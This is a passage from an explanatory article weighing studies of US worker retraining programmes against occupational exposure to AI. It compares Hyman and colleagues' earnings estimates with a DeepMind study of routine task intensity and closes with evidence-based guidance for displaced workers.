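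The earnings gains also leave out what trainees gave up. Those from exposed occupations spent almost two quarters longer in the programme than their matches. If a trainee lost two quarters of earnings as a result, at $10,949 a quarter, a gain of $1,466 a quarter would take nearly four years to make up the loss. The researchers followed trainees for only three quarters after the programme, so they cannot show whether the gain lasts that long.

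### Rising returns in the revised version

Hyman and colleagues have since revised the paper to cover 1.9 million training spells from 2012 to 2024. The new abstract drops the 25% and 29% comparisons and emphasises change over time. Trainees from less exposed occupations had high returns throughout. For those from exposed occupations, the return rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–2024. (On the website of the National Bureau of Economic Research, Hyman and colleagues give slightly different figures of $1,000 and $3,000.)

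They attribute most of these gains to people moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to an expansion of courses that build skills complementary to AI. These skills need not be AI literacy, because skills that AI cannot supply can also become more valuable.

The August 2025 version suggested that a shortage of workers had helped. Employers who struggled to fill posts may have hired people they would normally have rejected, reassured by a training certificate. If so, returns may be lower now that US employers are hiring so few people.

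### What "AI retrainable" means

The August 2025 version estimates that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable". An occupation qualifies if, on average, the people who trained after leaving it saw both their earnings and their AI exposure rise at least as much as those of their matches. Higher exposure counts as favourable here. The lower estimate uses the older exposure measure, and the higher one uses ratings of what large language models can do. Among occupations that were highly exposed to begin with, only 21% to 23% qualify.

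Between 26% and 34% of trainees beat their match on both earnings and exposure, but chance alone could produce shares close to these. If training made no difference, a trainee would have a roughly even chance of beating their match on each outcome. If the two outcomes were also unrelated, about a quarter of trainees (0.5 × 0.5) would beat their match on both.

Qualifying does not make a worker safe from AI either. Hyman and colleagues also rank 23 broad groups of occupations by how well their workers retrain for better-paid, more exposed work, and legal occupations come first. Paralegals, the largest occupation in that group, moved into jobs such as insurance claims clerk, which is similar to the job Joan lost in the earlier example. Customer service representatives ranked near the bottom because many became truck drivers or movers, although those jobs are less exposed to AI.

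### Why the DeepMind study looks more pessimistic

Jacobs and Canedy studied an older kind of automation. They used "routine task intensity", which measures how much of a job consists of repetitive mental or manual tasks that conventional software and machines could do. They chose it over a measure of AI exposure because AI had barely affected employment before 2023, and because exposure does not show whether AI will help workers or replace them.

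Each participant received a score from −1 to 1. The change in wages made up half of the score, and the changes in routine mental work and routine manual work made up a quarter each. The median score was 0.01, so the typical participant ended up roughly where they had started. About 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

Among trainees, 76% earned more afterwards, but only 39% moved to jobs where the mental tasks were less routine and 29% to jobs where the manual tasks were less routine, compared with about 22% of people without training. Jacobs and Canedy call this a slight increase, which seems to understate the difference between 22% and 39%, though trainees may have differed from the others in many ways.

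On average, trainees moved into jobs with slightly more routine work, with shifts of 0.02 for mental tasks and 0.06 for manual ones. The paper describes these shifts as small improvements, but its formula for the score subtracts them, so a positive number means more routine work. Subtracting them for trainees gives 0.5 × 0.17 − 0.25 × 0.02 − 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.065, close to the paper's average score of 0.06, whereas adding them would give 0.105. The increase in routine manual work makes sense because trainees' most common new job was driving a truck.

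Wage gains may partly be a return to normal earnings, because people often enter training after their earnings dip. Suppose a cashier who usually earns $6,000 a quarter loses hours, earns $4,000, and then enters training. If the cashier earns $6,000 again a year later, a before-and-after comparison shows a $2,000 gain that the course may not have caused. When Jacobs and Canedy matched trainees with similar participants, the trainees scored 0.009 lower, a negligible difference. Apprentices scored 0.038 higher than their matches, but they were harder to match well because they differed more from other participants.

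These results also rest on far fewer than 23 million records, because Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the score for only about 230,000 periods of participation. Roughly a third of these were from Mississippi, where local boards report occupations much more often than elsewhere.

### How both results can hold

If a customer service representative became a truck driver and earned more, Hyman and colleagues would count higher earnings and a move into work less exposed to AI, since a language model can answer customers but cannot drive a truck. Jacobs and Canedy would record the same higher wage but also a move into more routine manual work.

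Hyman and colleagues estimated the effect of training on people who received it, while most of Jacobs and Canedy's participants received none. This difference may explain why returns to training rose in 2022–2024 although the share of all participants with a positive score fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023. If people without training fared worse in those years, trainees' lead could have grown even as overall results declined.

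Some disagreement remains. Wages make up half of Jacobs and Canedy's score, so a large wage gain from training should have raised their matched estimate. A move into more routine work might have cancelled out that increase, but Jacobs and Canedy report only the combined score.

Randomised trials suggest that the large gains in Hyman and colleagues' paper are at least partly due to who enters training. A national trial of an earlier US programme, run from 1987 to 1992, found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, according to Jacobs. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* combines 56 randomised US studies and finds that employment rose by two to three percentage points among people offered a place. The average gain in earnings was $800 a year, according to the news outlet Work Shift, and the courses cost about $13,000 per participant.

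A gain of $1,466 a quarter is $5,864 a year, more than seven times the average gain in the trials. That average is lowered by people who turned down their place, but even if only half accepted, the gain per trainee would be about $1,600 a year. Recent worker shortages may explain some of the remaining difference.

A few programmes in the trials raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. They screened applicants intensively, followed local demand for skills and let employers help decide what to teach. Work Shift reports that attempts to copy them have often failed, partly because building relationships with employers can take years.

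### Whether to teach AI or another occupation

The trainees in Hyman and colleagues' sample had earned about $40,000 a year on average and may have lost their jobs for any reason. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, warns in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* against concluding that everyone should enter a training programme. More than a third of the trainees from exposed occupations had a college degree, so the group bore some resemblance to professionals. But an engineer who earns $100,000 can lose much more income than a cashier.

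In the DeepMind study, 49% of people in the Dislocated Worker programme had a positive score, compared with 66% in the Adult programme, whose participants typically start from lower pay. According to Anthropic's review, even the most successful programmes were not designed for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to regain their former incomes.

For an office clerk whose job is disappearing, the evidence favours learning another occupation, preferably one with a recognised qualification. For example, nursing assistants who became registered nurses earned more without moving into work more exposed to AI.

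The retraining records offer almost no guidance to a transportation engineer who still has a job. A course on AI would take days and might help the engineer judge a supplier's claims or spot a faulty traffic forecast. Training as a nurse would take years and mean giving up a good salary, so it makes sense only if engineering jobs are disappearing, which is hard to know in advance. The first large federal training programme, set up in 1962 partly in response to automation, typically prepared women for clerical work, which is now among the occupations most exposed to AI.

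Jacobs adds that if good jobs are scarce, even a successful course may only change who gets them.

A laid-off planner may benefit more from starting with counselling than with either kind of course. In a national randomised evaluation of WIOA's predecessor, intensive one-to-one counselling improved employment and earnings, while access to training had no positive effect in the first 30 months. Jacobs, however, calls the evidence inconclusive. A counsellor who knows the local market could find out whether other agencies are still hiring planners before the worker spends two years training for another occupation.
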